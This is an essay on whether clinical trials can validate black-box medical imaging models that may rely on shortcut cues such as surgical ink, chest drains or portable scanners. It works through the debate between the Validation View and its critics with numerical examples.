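*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) restates the view and adds that explanations can do harm, because people find it hard not to read them as causal. A doctor may then trust a poor model because its explanation fits what the doctor already believes, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. A dermatologist might well stop using a melanoma classifier after learning that it responds to surgical ink. Supporters of the Validation View would consider that a mistake if a trial had shown that patients did better with the classifier.

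London, though, asks for evaluation before and after trials as well. He wants developers to specify the task a model is for, test it on several datasets and look for the conditions under which it fails. Prospective trials would then compare it with standard care on clinically important outcomes, and hospitals would keep auditing it after adopting it.

### Treating a cue as a proxy marker

Doctors already rely on many signs that are not themselves the disease. C-reactive protein, for example, rises with inflammation from many causes, and doctors measure it in the blood to help judge whether a patient has an infection. If ink reliably accompanies melanoma in a particular clinic, a classifier that responds to ink is arguably using another such marker. The ink reflects a doctor's behaviour rather than the tumour's biology, but this doesn't affect how well it predicts melanoma in that clinic.

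A blood test can give a doctor new information, whereas a classifier that responds to ink on the skin partly repeats the suspicion that led the doctor to mark it. Supporters of trials can accept this, because a trial that compares care with and without the model should find little benefit if the model only repeats what doctors know. A pneumothorax model that mainly detects chest drains, which are used to treat the condition, would not help untreated patients get treatment sooner. A trial that measured time to treatment could show this, and the hospital could reject the model without ever learning about the drains. The trial would then have revealed the shortcut only indirectly, through the model's disappointing performance.

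This defence assumes that relying on a shortcut would worsen the results the trial measures. Critics reply that a shortcut will improve those results whenever its cue persists in the trial setting. Their argument is clearest when the trial's endpoint is accuracy.

Holm raises a different objection, based on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. In an example Holm takes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can say that the model is accurate and describe the side effects, but cannot tell the patient why the model ranked this option first. Holm thinks validation may sometimes be enough, but not for decisions of this kind.

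The example concerns a choice of treatment, whereas most imaging models only detect a disease. But Holm also says that clinicians must combine a model's output with what else they know about the patient. A shortcut makes that harder, as the double counting of falls in the hip fracture study illustrates. The result of a randomised trial of doctors using such a model would include the effect of these mistakes, so the Validation View can accommodate the problem on average. But the trial would not help a radiologist decide how much weight to give the score for the next patient.

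### The model that rated asthmatic patients low-risk

The best-known dispute about whether to trial an unexplained model concerns patient records, not images, but it is much like the chest drain problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight.

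The project also tested a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher, so a model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

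The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they kept it out of the planned clinical trial because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived more often because of prompt treatment. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

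Their caution seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model, which shows how each feature contributes to the risk, on one of the original datasets, which had 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, possibly because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers believed the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern, along with one for heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable system had produced no rules about either condition.

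London replies that whether the asthma prediction is an error depends on what the model is for. If the aim is to predict who will die under standard care, the prediction is correct. If the aim is to decide who needs hospital care, the data are inadequate because they record what happened to patients after doctors had treated them. London therefore recommends working out which decision the data can support, validating the model for that decision and not using it for others. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, since he considers the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

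London's rule would prevent many harmful uses of imaging models that rely on shortcuts. A hospital that had validated a pneumothorax model on ward patients, many of them with chest drains, could not assume that it worked in the emergency department. The rule would apply because the patients and the decision were different, even if no one knew that the model relied on drains.

However, validating the pneumonia model for admission decisions would mean letting it influence who goes home. A silent study could not replace that test, because doctors would continue to send asthmatic patients to intensive care, most of those patients would survive, and the model's low-risk predictions would look right. The error would appear only in a trial that changed patients' care, after some of them had been harmed. The researchers in the 1990s were unwilling to take that risk.

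Even then, the main result might not show the harm. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients in each group, including 100 with asthma. Five asthmatic patients die in the group with ordinary care, and 15 die in the group where the model sends them home. At the death rate in the 2015 dataset (10.86%), about 217 patients would die in each group, and chance alone would commonly produce a difference of around 20 deaths between the groups. Ten additional deaths would be easy to miss, and any benefit to other patients could outweigh them in the total. The harm would be much easier to see in separate results for asthmatic patients, but someone would have to think of checking asthma.

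The pneumonia data also weaken the assumption that a transparent model must be much less accurate. Caruana and colleagues' transparent model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which is less transparent. They didn't report a new neural network for comparison. Their data also came as 46 named features, and the pixels of an X-ray have no such names, so developers of imaging models can't simply copy this solution.

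### Reliability as more than a record of success

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend black-box models with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that people are justified in a belief if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. In the same way, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time.

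Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation compare results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result is an artefact of how someone built the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations covers experience with designing and running such systems.
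- Expert knowledge covers the judgement of specialists who assess the system.

A trial supplies validation and adds to the history of implementations, but it does little for robustness unless its conditions vary. This looks like a concession that a trial alone is not enough. Durán (2025) is more explicit in *Beyond transparency*, where reliability means a tendency to give true outputs in most cases, not just a track record.

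Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals, with an AUC of 0.954. To check that it had not merely overfitted, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its outputs even so, because what counts as criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which facial features do not determine. The random-label check would not have detected a shortcut either, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with every feature of the photographs, including any that the network used as a shortcut.

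None of this requires researchers to know the network's internal workings. Durán's indicators, for example, include tests on out-of-distribution data, which can be run without that knowledge. London also asks for robustness tests, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Grote calls London an outcome reliabilist and places Durán and Jongsma nearer to process reliabilists, who care about how a result is produced as well as how often it is right.

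Durán and Jongsma are less clear about transparency. They argue that a tool for explaining a black box is itself opaque, so it can't establish that the box deserves trust. They present computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require transparency, yet they also propose transparency as an additional indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. If they mean this literally, no trial could be enough on its own.

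Grote complains that computational reliabilism is too vague to guide anyone, because its supporters haven't said how to apply the indicators to medical models or what level of accuracy and robustness is acceptable. This is a serious gap when it comes to shortcuts. A melanoma classifier might pass a robustness test that slightly blurs or darkens its images but fail one that adds ink. Only the second test would expose the shortcut, and computational reliabilism provides no way to choose it.

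Deciding which patients to count is similarly difficult. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a reliable process as one that usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. A pneumothorax model might meet that definition for all patients together but not for patients without drains. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that whether a model outperforms doctors may depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison. For pneumothorax, there is a reason to focus on patients without drains, since they are the ones who still need a diagnosis, but someone has to recognise that group before a trial can report on it.

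### Whether a trial result transfers

Grote's main objection to London is that drug trials are a poor guide to trials of models. Researchers often claim that a drug's effect will carry over to ordinary practice if the trial included all relevant groups of patients. But a model's performance can change severely even between hospitals in the same city. Grote mentions a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. But at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images impossible to grade.

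The difference between drug trials and trials of imaging models is one of degree, as Grote suggests in the notes. Philosophers of science dispute how far drug trial results carry over, and drug trials also leave out some groups of patients. The Thai case isn't clearly an example of shortcut learning, because a model that examines the right part of the eye can still fail on poor images. The evidence from chest X-rays and pathology slides is more relevant, since those models had learned to use features that differ between hospitals. A new scanner can change a model's answer, but it doesn't change how a patient's body responds to a drug.

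A supporter of trials can reply with a narrower claim, that the model works at the hospital that tested it, under the conditions of the test. Medicine already approves drugs only for particular conditions, and London wants similar limits on models. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. They cite Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. This reply answers Grote's objection as far as other hospitals are concerned, but the approach is expensive because each new hospital would need its own evidence.

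This view is less successful when a cue changes at the same hospital. Hatherley describes three ways in which the data a model receives can drift from the data it learned from. A hospital may replace its software, the local population may change, or people may behave differently, for instance when a celebrity's diagnosis leads more patients to seek a test. Any of these could also change the link between a cue and a disease.

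Suppose a pneumothorax model detects 90% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without one. During the trial, 80% of the hospital's pneumothorax patients have a drain, so the model's sensitivity is 84%. The hospital then decides to let more small pneumothoraces heal on their own, and the share of patients with a drain falls to 30%. The model's sensitivity drops to 69%, although the scanners, staff and model are the same.

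A supporter could say that the trial's result no longer applies because its conditions have changed. That is correct, but the hospital would have to know that the use of drains was one of those conditions. It can't list every staff habit and repeat the trial whenever one changes. To pick out the habits that matter, it needs to know which cues the model uses, and the Validation View was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

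The better reply is to keep auditing the model after deployment, as London asks. Regular audits could detect the fall from 84% to 69% without identifying its cause. This makes the position more defensible, but the evidence then comes from the trial and the audits together. Audits also take time, because the hospital must find out which patients really had a pneumothorax. A patient whom the model wrongly cleared may never have another scan, so an audit that counts only confirmed cases could miss many of these errors.

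Developers often respond to such a decline by retraining the model on newer data. Hatherley warns that even small updates can change a model's behaviour dramatically, and that the latest version is not necessarily the most accurate. The retrained model may have stopped relying on drains or learned a new shortcut, and the original trial tested neither possibility.

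## The argument that a trial rewards a persistent shortcut

Audits can detect a shortcut once the link between the cue and the disease has changed, because the model's results get worse. Critics of the Validation View worry more about the period before that, when the link holds and the results look good. They argue that a good trial result is equally consistent with a model that detects the disease and a model that detects a cue accompanying the disease at the trial site. If they are right, a hospital can run a large, careful trial and still not know which kind of model it has adopted.

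### Two models with the same results

In a hypothetical trial, a hospital tests pneumonia models on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. Staff use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, who include 160 of the 200 with pneumonia and 80 of the 800 without it. Everyone else has an X-ray on a fixed machine in the radiology department.

One model, the scanner rule, flags every portable image and ignores the lungs. It flags 160 of the 200 patients with pneumonia (a sensitivity of 80%) and leaves 720 of the 800 others unflagged (a specificity of 90%). Another, the lung model, uses only the lungs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on both kinds of scanner. A mixed model follows the scanner rule in a randomly chosen share *w* of cases and the lung model in the rest. Its sensitivity is *w* × 80% + (1 − *w*) × 80% = 80% for every *w*, and its specificity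 is likewise 90%.

| Patients | Number | Scanner rule flags | Lung model flags | Mixed model flags (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 160 | 160 | 128 | 144 |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 40 | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| No pneumonia, portable scanner | 80 | 80 | 8 | 44 |
| No pneumonia, fixed scanner | 720 | 0 | 72 | 36 |
| All with pneumonia | 200 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| All without pneumonia | 800 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

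A pooled measure of accuracy, which counts all the trial's patients together, uses only the last two rows, and these are the same for every model. Each model classifies 880 of the 1,000 patients correctly, two-thirds of the patients it flags have pneumonia, and its AUC is 0.85. All three measures are functions of the joint distribution of the model's output *Ŷ* and the disease *Y*, so models with the same joint distribution must get the same results. This also holds for models that give a score instead of a yes or no, since the AUC depends only on the joint distribution of score and disease.

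The scanner, *C*, enters only when someone splits the sensitivity into its parts:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *C* = 1) × P(*C* = 1 | *Y* = 1) + P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *C* = 0) × P(*C* = 0 | *Y* = 1)

Let *a* be the model's sensitivity on portable images and *b* its sensitivity on fixed ones. Let *c* and *d* be the shares of patients without pneumonia whom it wrongly flags on each. The trial's results then amount to two equations:

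0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.8

0.1*c* + 0.9*d* = 0.1

Two equations cannot determine four unknowns. Both the scanner rule (*a* = *c* = 1, *b* = *d* = 0) and the lung model (*a* = *b* = 0.8, *c* = *d* = 0.1) satisfy them. A trial with a million patients would measure the 80% and the 90% more precisely, but would still give only two equations.

The unknowns matter when the hospital changes how it uses its scanners. If it images everyone in bed during an outbreak, to keep infectious patients out of the radiology department, the model's sensitivity becomes *a* and its specificity becomes 1 − *c*. The trial's results show that *a* is between 75% and 100%, but *c* could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the trial provided no information about the new specificity.

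| Model | Sensitivity and specificity in the trial | If every patient has a portable X-ray | If no patient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner rule | 80%, 90% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Lung model | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% |
| Mixed model (*w* = 0.5) | 80%, 90% | 90%, 45% | 40%, 95% |

Portable images are often poorer than fixed ones, and so harder to interpret. The table does not account for this, so in practice the lung model would probably lose some accuracy as well.

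*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) describes the difference between such models in general terms. It considers a set of patient distributions in which the share of patients with the disease stays constant but the link between disease and cue varies. It calls a model risk-invariant if its risk, meaning its average loss, is the same on all of them. Any model that doesn't rely on the cue, such as the lung model, must be risk-invariant, but the scanner rule isn't. A trial at one hospital measures risk on only one of these distributions, so it can't show whether the risk would be the same on the others.

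*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about tests for discrimination that use only an algorithm's score, the real outcome and a protected attribute such as race. These tests use more information than an accuracy endpoint does, but no information about how the algorithm produced the score. The paper describes two situations. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a stand-in for race, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is a person's wealth, which is correlated with race but directly affects whether they repay a loan. Both situations can produce the same joint distribution of score, outcome and race, so no test of this kind can distinguish them.

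The same ambiguity could affect a pneumonia trial that did record the scanner. If a model were more sensitive on images from portable scanners, it might be responding to the scanner, or patients who cannot leave their beds might have more extensive pneumonia that is easier to see. Pooled accuracy is even weaker evidence of whether a model uses the shortcut, because it isn't broken down by scanner.

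### When using the cue improves the score

The scanner rule and the lung model perform equally well, but a model that uses both the scanner and the lungs can do better. Suppose a model flags a patient only if the lungs look abnormal and the image came from a portable scanner, and that the lung model's errors are unrelated to the scanner. It flags 128 of the patients with pneumonia and 8 of the others, so it is right about 920 of 1,000 patients, compared with 880 for the scanner rule or the lung model alone. Its sensitivity is lower, at 64%, but a developer could avoid that by having the model output the number of signs present as a score and choosing a different threshold. That score has an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for either sign alone.

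A developer who tested both models at this hospital and chose the more accurate one would therefore choose the one that depends on the scanner. Because that model requires both signs, it would flag nobody in a clinic without portable scanners. This is a stronger objection to accuracy trials than the tie, because here the trial gives the developer a reason to prefer the shortcut.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, make a similar argument about surgical ink. A dermatologist who marks a mole may know things that the photograph doesn't show, such as how quickly the mole has grown. The ink carries information that is nowhere else in the image, so the model that scores best on such images has to use it. They call this a structural failure because the training task conflicts with what doctors want from the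 model. Training the same network again on the same images would produce the same fault.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues focus more on cases where the cue is redundant. If the lungs alone were enough to diagnose nearly every patient, using the scanner as a cue would neither improve nor reduce a model's accuracy. Many different networks would then be about equally accurate on in-distribution data, and which one a developer got would depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many such networks and provides no basis for choosing among them.

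To find out how common this is, they trained the same model several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. One experiment used ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, trained on images from the United States and India taken with four types of camera. The copies had similar AUCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a fifth type of camera, which was not used for the training images, and chance would not easily explain the difference in spread (*p* = 0.007). The probabilities from two of the copies were similarly reliable on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

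D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. The copies varied most on two skin types. The variation was largely consistent with sampling noise for one (*p* = 0.29) and seemed more systematic for the other (*p* = 0.03). This evidence was weaker, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

These experiments show that equally accurate imaging models can behave differently in new conditions. They don't show that the copies relied on different cues, since a copy might do badly with a new camera merely because its pictures look unfamiliar. The experiments on language models give more direct evidence about shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a widely used language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%.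 The researchers then measured how closely each version's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in various professions. Relying on that share is a shortcut when the sentence already makes the answer clear. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and accuracy alone could not have shown which versions relied on the stereotype most.

If imaging models behave the same way, retraining a pneumonia model, even on the same images with the same code, could make it depend more on the scanner than the trial version did, without changing its accuracy on a held-out set.

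D'Amour and colleagues still want developers to test models in the clinical settings where they will be used, and also to run stress tests, which check for specific behaviour that ordinary test data would not reveal. These include comparing subgroups of patients, testing on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, and altering individual images to see whether the output changes.

### What randomisation balances

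Randomised trials are known for dealing with hidden factors, but randomisation might not expose the scanner rule. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, explain that assigning patients by chance makes characteristics such as age, health and wealth statistically independent of the treatment. They think this reasoning carries over to AI fairly easily, because patients who receive AI-assisted care will be no more likely than the others to have characteristics that favour a good outcome.

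Suppose the hospital in the example recruits 2,000 patients and tosses a coin for each to decide whether a model assists with their care. Apart from small chance differences, each group has 1,000 patients, 200 of them with pneumonia. In each group, 160 of the patients with pneumonia and 80 of the other 800 have portable X-rays. Scanner use is therefore balanced between the groups. Within each group, however, two-thirds of the patients with portable X-rays have pneumonia, compared with about one in twenty of the others. A model that follows the scanner rule will still have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

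If *T* records which group a patient is in, randomisation ensures that

P(*C*, *Y* | *T* = 1) = P(*C*, *Y* | *T* = 0)

Under this equation, the association between scanner and disease is the same in both groups, but it can be of any strength. The trial assigns the tool at random, while doctors still decide who gets the portable scanner by judging which patients can leave their beds. Breaking the link between scanner and disease would require a different experiment, in which patients are randomly assigned to scanners.

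If the trial finds that doctors detect more pneumonia with the scanner rule than without it, that may also be a correct estimate of the rule's effect on those patients at that hospital, so the shortcut isn't a bias in the usual sense. But the result isn't evidence of how the model recognises pneumonia, or of how it would do if the hospital used its scanners differently.

Genin and Grote stress that randomisation is necessary for an unbiased estimate but not sufficient, because problems can arise afterwards. Doctors might compete with the algorithm, or more experienced doctors might end up treating most of the patients in one group. Trial designers can address some of these problems, as when one endoscopy trial gave the doctors in its comparison group a sham AI so that they wouldn't know which group they were in. Such precautions make the comparison fairer, but they don't change the link between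 the cue and the disease.

The number of hospitals matters more here than the number of patients. Each hospital has its own scanners and practices, so a trial across many hospitals is more likely to include one where the link between the shortcut and the disease is weaker. Early randomised trials covered few hospitals. Genin and Grote cite a 2020 commentary that found seven completed trials of AI assistance in real clinical settings, six of them in four hospitals in China.

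### Cues that survive a change of hospital

Whether the link would be weaker elsewhere depends on where the cue comes from. In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech points out that some cues may remain predictive at new hospitals and still not be worth learning. Clinicians everywhere order portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to get out of bed, so a model that learned to associate portable images with pneumonia would probably keep much of its accuracy at another hospital.

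Zech illustrates the point with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image by how much they raised or lowered a network's prediction. In one X-ray of an enlarged heart, the network gave weight to the heart but also to the printed word "PORTABLE" and the technician's marker. In another, from an ordinary scanner, the area around the marker lowered the prediction. The pneumonia examples are more worrying. In one, the network ranked the X-ray higher than 97.5% of the dataset for probability of pneumonia, even though two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung lowered the prediction. The bottom edge of the image raised it most.

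These are a few selected images, and heat maps show only roughly what a network uses. Zech also could not measure how strongly portable scanners were linked to each disease, because the NIH dataset does not record which images are portable. But the practice is well established, so the claim that this cue would persist is plausible even without those measurements. Zech and colleagues make the same point in their published study, and add that models which exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

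Even if every hospital follows the same practice, its link with disease can vary because hospitals treat different patients. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the same study, reports that 31,838 of the 39,574 Mount Sinai X-rays with a label for scanner type were portable, or about 80%. All the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, who can presumably walk to the radiology department. A model that used portable scanning as a cue for disease might do equally well on the wards of two hospitals but fail in an outpatient clinic at either one. Moving the trial to a different department may therefore be a harder test of such a model than moving it to a different city.

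A shortcut can also go unnoticed when the link is not exactly the same. Suppose a second hospital uses portable scanners for 140 of its 200 patients with pneumonia and 96 of its 800 other patients. At this hospital, the mixed model that follows the scanner half the time would have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 89%. With 200 cases of pneumonia, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 69% to 81%, so the researchers could not rule out that it was still 80%. They would probably report that the model had performed as expected.

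Cues that come from how a dataset was assembled, such as the marker styles in the COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues studied, are much less likely to persist in a prospective trial. A model that relied on marker style would do badly in a single working hospital, and a prospective study would show this even if nobody had thought about markers.

Trials do sometimes expose overestimates. Genin and Grote mention a randomised trial in which a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts was less accurate than senior consultants, although an earlier retrospective study had found an advantage for AI. They don't attribute the difference to a shortcut, and it could have other causes.

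Models that rely on accidents of data collection therefore tend to fail a trial, while models that rely on clinical routine tend to pass. Those that pass may still use shortcuts, and any such shortcuts are likely to be connected to the way doctors care for their patients.

### Cues that disappear when a hospital adopts the model

Phuntsho and colleagues describe a shortcut as failing when someone removes or reverses the cue, or when the model moves to a new setting. Adopting a model can also remove a cue unintentionally, as D'Amour and colleagues point out about surgical ink. Clinicians mark moles they already find suspicious, so the ink records their judgement. A clinic that uses a model to help make that judgement has to photograph moles beforehand, when there is no ink on the skin.

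Lin and colleagues tested a similar case in fetal ultrasound. When sonographers find a good view of an organ, they freeze the image, type a label and place calipers (small markers that show where to measure). Models trained on stored images therefore learn from pictures that contain these annotations. A model that outlines organs during the scan has to work before the annotations exist.

One study trained a network to outline organs on 3,775 third-trimester images, then tested it on annotated images and on copies with the annotations removed by software. It scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for none to 100 for a perfect match. Without annotations, the score fell from about 77 to 71 for the head, 82 to 79 for the abdomen, 94 to 92 for the femur and 76 to 72 for the cervix. The software might have left traces that lowered the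 scores, so this test alone isn't conclusive.

Their second test avoids that problem. They used 110 screen recordings of real examinations at one hospital, and compared the network's outline just after the sonographer froze the image with its outline after the annotations were added. The underlying ultrasound image was the same, but the outlines changed. Their average overlap was about 82 for the cervix and between 89 and 95 for the other views. The outlines from a network trained on images without annotations changed much less, with average overlaps between 95 and 99. The effect was modest for most organs, but it appeared under the conditions in which the model would be used.

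Whether a trial would detect this kind of failure depends on when the model receives the image. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026) states that data from silent studies reflect the true conditions of deployment, including the mix of patients, variations in imaging and the workflow. This is true of the patients and scanners, but not of any part of the workflow that adoption will change, because a silent study deliberately leaves the workflow alone.

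The recent paper *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a chest X-ray system that ran silently in Britain's National Health Service. Existing workflows did not change, which helped the hospital to approve the study. Running a model silently protects patients from untested advice, but it also preserves every cue that the existing workflow creates. For example, if dermatologists marked the skin before it was photographed, a melanoma model that relied on the ink would do well throughout a silent study and could fail once the clinic began using it.

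Silent studies can detect some timing problems if the model receives its inputs at the point where it would run in practice. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside a hospital's electronic records, notes that silent deployment can reveal faults in how developers selected their original patients, such as excluding people based on facts that would be known only after the model had run. An ultrasound study would need to send the model live images before the sonographer adds calipers, instead of the annotated images in the archive. A study of moles might need to take an extra photograph before the dermatologist's examination.

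Silent studies have no standard form, so readers of a published one may find it hard to tell at which point in the workflow the model received its images. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring how a model behaves under "natural differences from the training conditions", which already exist at the site. For example, a new file format made the kidney model of Kwong and colleagues fail, and their silent study exposed the problem. A silent study can't expose a change that will happen only when the hospital starts acting on the model's output.

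That change can occur in a live study, where clinicians see the output. If the clinic photographs moles in the model group before marking them, the ink disappears from the images and the classifier's accuracy falls. But the protocol may keep the old order, with the dermatologist marking the mole, photographing it and only then consulting the model. Some habits also change slowly, so a trial of a few months might end before doctors have adjusted to the model.

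Live studies often measure the accuracy of the doctor using the model, which further complicates their results. Genin and Grote describe a 2020 experiment in which less experienced dermatologists tended to accept an AI's diagnosis even when they had been confident of a different one. Experienced dermatologists usually changed their minds only when they were unsure. Experienced doctors in a trial might therefore overrule many of the errors caused by a shortcut, which could conceal it. The same model could do more harm in a clinic with junior staff. The trials that Genin and Grote reviewed often enrolled only four to eight clinicians, so a single experienced doctor could noticeably affect the result.

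### The four premises

The argument that a trial cannot detect a shortcut depends on four premises:

- The cue persists, so its link with the disease is the same at the trial site as in the training data.
- The endpoint is pooled accuracy.
- Nobody records the cue or analyses the results by it.
- The trial does not change the cue.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows mathematically, and a larger sample or better randomisation will not help. If one is false, the trial could reveal the shortcut but won't necessarily. When the cue does not persist, accuracy will usually fall, but the researchers may not know why. A trial with a care endpoint could show that a model brings no benefit without showing that a cue is the reason. In the pneumonia example, recording the scanner would expose the scanner rule at once, because the rule flags none of the 40 patients with pneumonia who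 used the fixed machine. But a model that follows the scanner in only a tenth of cases would flag about 29 of those patients, while the lung model would flag 32, and a trial of that size could not reliably tell the two models apart.

A trial's designers choose its endpoint, what its staff record and whether to change the cue. They have much less control over whether the cue persists, and they usually can't check this without knowing which cue the model uses. They can make persistence less likely by choosing hospitals and departments that differ from those that supplied the training images. This helps even with cues they haven't thought of, but not with cues that come from a practice every hospital shares.

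The argument shows that a model can succeed in a trial while relying on a shortcut, but not how often this has happened. Counting successful trials can't answer that question, so researchers would have to take models that succeeded in trials and retest them with the suspected cues removed. Supporters of the Validation View can also accept the whole argument and reply that the hospital still has a model that works under its present conditions. That reply is reasonable if the hospital needs accuracy across all patients taken together, but the model's accuracy may be of little use for patients whose doctors already suspect pneumonia.

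## Whether the trial measures accuracy or benefit to patients

The choice of endpoint matters most for cues that clinicians create, such as a chest drain or ink on the skin. A model that relies on these cues repeats the doctor's own judgement, which counts as a success when the trial measures accuracy. But the trial should show no gain on a care endpoint such as time to treatment, because nobody acts differently as a result.

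The reasoning can be written as an equation. Let *K* be everything the treating doctor knows, including the fact that the patient has a drain. If the model's output *Ŷ* depends only on the drain, then

P(*Y* = 1 | *K*, *Ŷ*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *K*)

where *Y* = 1 means that the patient has the disease. The probability of disease is the same whether or not the doctor sees the output. This holds only for a doctor who knows about the drain. A colleague who has not yet seen the patient or the image might still learn something from the model.

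### A drain detector and a lung model

Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 patients with a pneumothorax, of whom 80 already have a drain and 20 still need one. One model flags every image that contains a drain, regardless of how the lungs look. Another uses the appearance of the lungs and detects 80% of cases, whether or not the patient has a drain. Both have a sensitivity of 80%, and if their specificity is also the same, a trial that measures accuracy will show no difference between them.

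To compare their effect on care, suppose radiologists read a flagged X-ray after one hour and any other X-ray after six hours, and doctors insert a drain as soon as they have the report. Only the 20 untreated patients can gain from a faster report. The drain detector flags none of them, so they all wait six hours, as they would without a model. The lung model flags 16 of them, so the 20 patients wait an average of (16 × 1 + 4 × 6) / 20 = 2 hours.

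| Model | Flagged, of 80 with a drain | Flagged, of 20 without a drain | Sensitivity | Average wait of the 20 untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | – | 6 hours |
| Drain detector | 80 | 0 | 80% | 6 hours |
| Lung model | 64 | 16 | 80% | 2 hours |
| Mixed model | 80 | 6 | 86% | 4.5 hours |

The drain detector could even do harm. It moves 80 already treated patients to the front of the queue, which might push the untreated patients further back.

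Time to treatment works well here because it excludes the patients who inflate the drain detector's apparent performance. Doctors treated them before the X-ray, so they have no waiting time to measure. The drawback is that only a fifth of the patients contribute to the result. A trial that recruited 500 patients with a pneumothorax would have about 100 to compare, split between two groups.

Some accuracy endpoints would also distinguish between the models. A randomised trial can measure how many cases radiologists find with and without a model's help, instead of how many the model finds alone. If unaided radiologists notice all 80 treated cases and 12 of the 20 untreated ones, their sensitivity is 92%. The drain detector would not improve on that, but the lung model would flag about 6 of the 8 cases they missed, which could bring their sensitivity to 98%. To distinguish between the models,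 the trial has to measure something that a model adds to ordinary care.

### What a care endpoint can miss

The mixed model in the table responds to drains but has also learned something about lungs. It flags all 80 treated patients and 6 of the 20 untreated ones. Its sensitivity is higher than the lung model's, but it saves untreated patients an average of only an hour and a half, compared with four hours for the lung model. A randomised trial against ordinary care could still correctly show that patients get treatment sooner with the mixed model. The hospital couldn't learn from that result that the model misses 70% of the untreated patients, who are the ones who need it, or that a better model would save more time. Benefit to patients is therefore not evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

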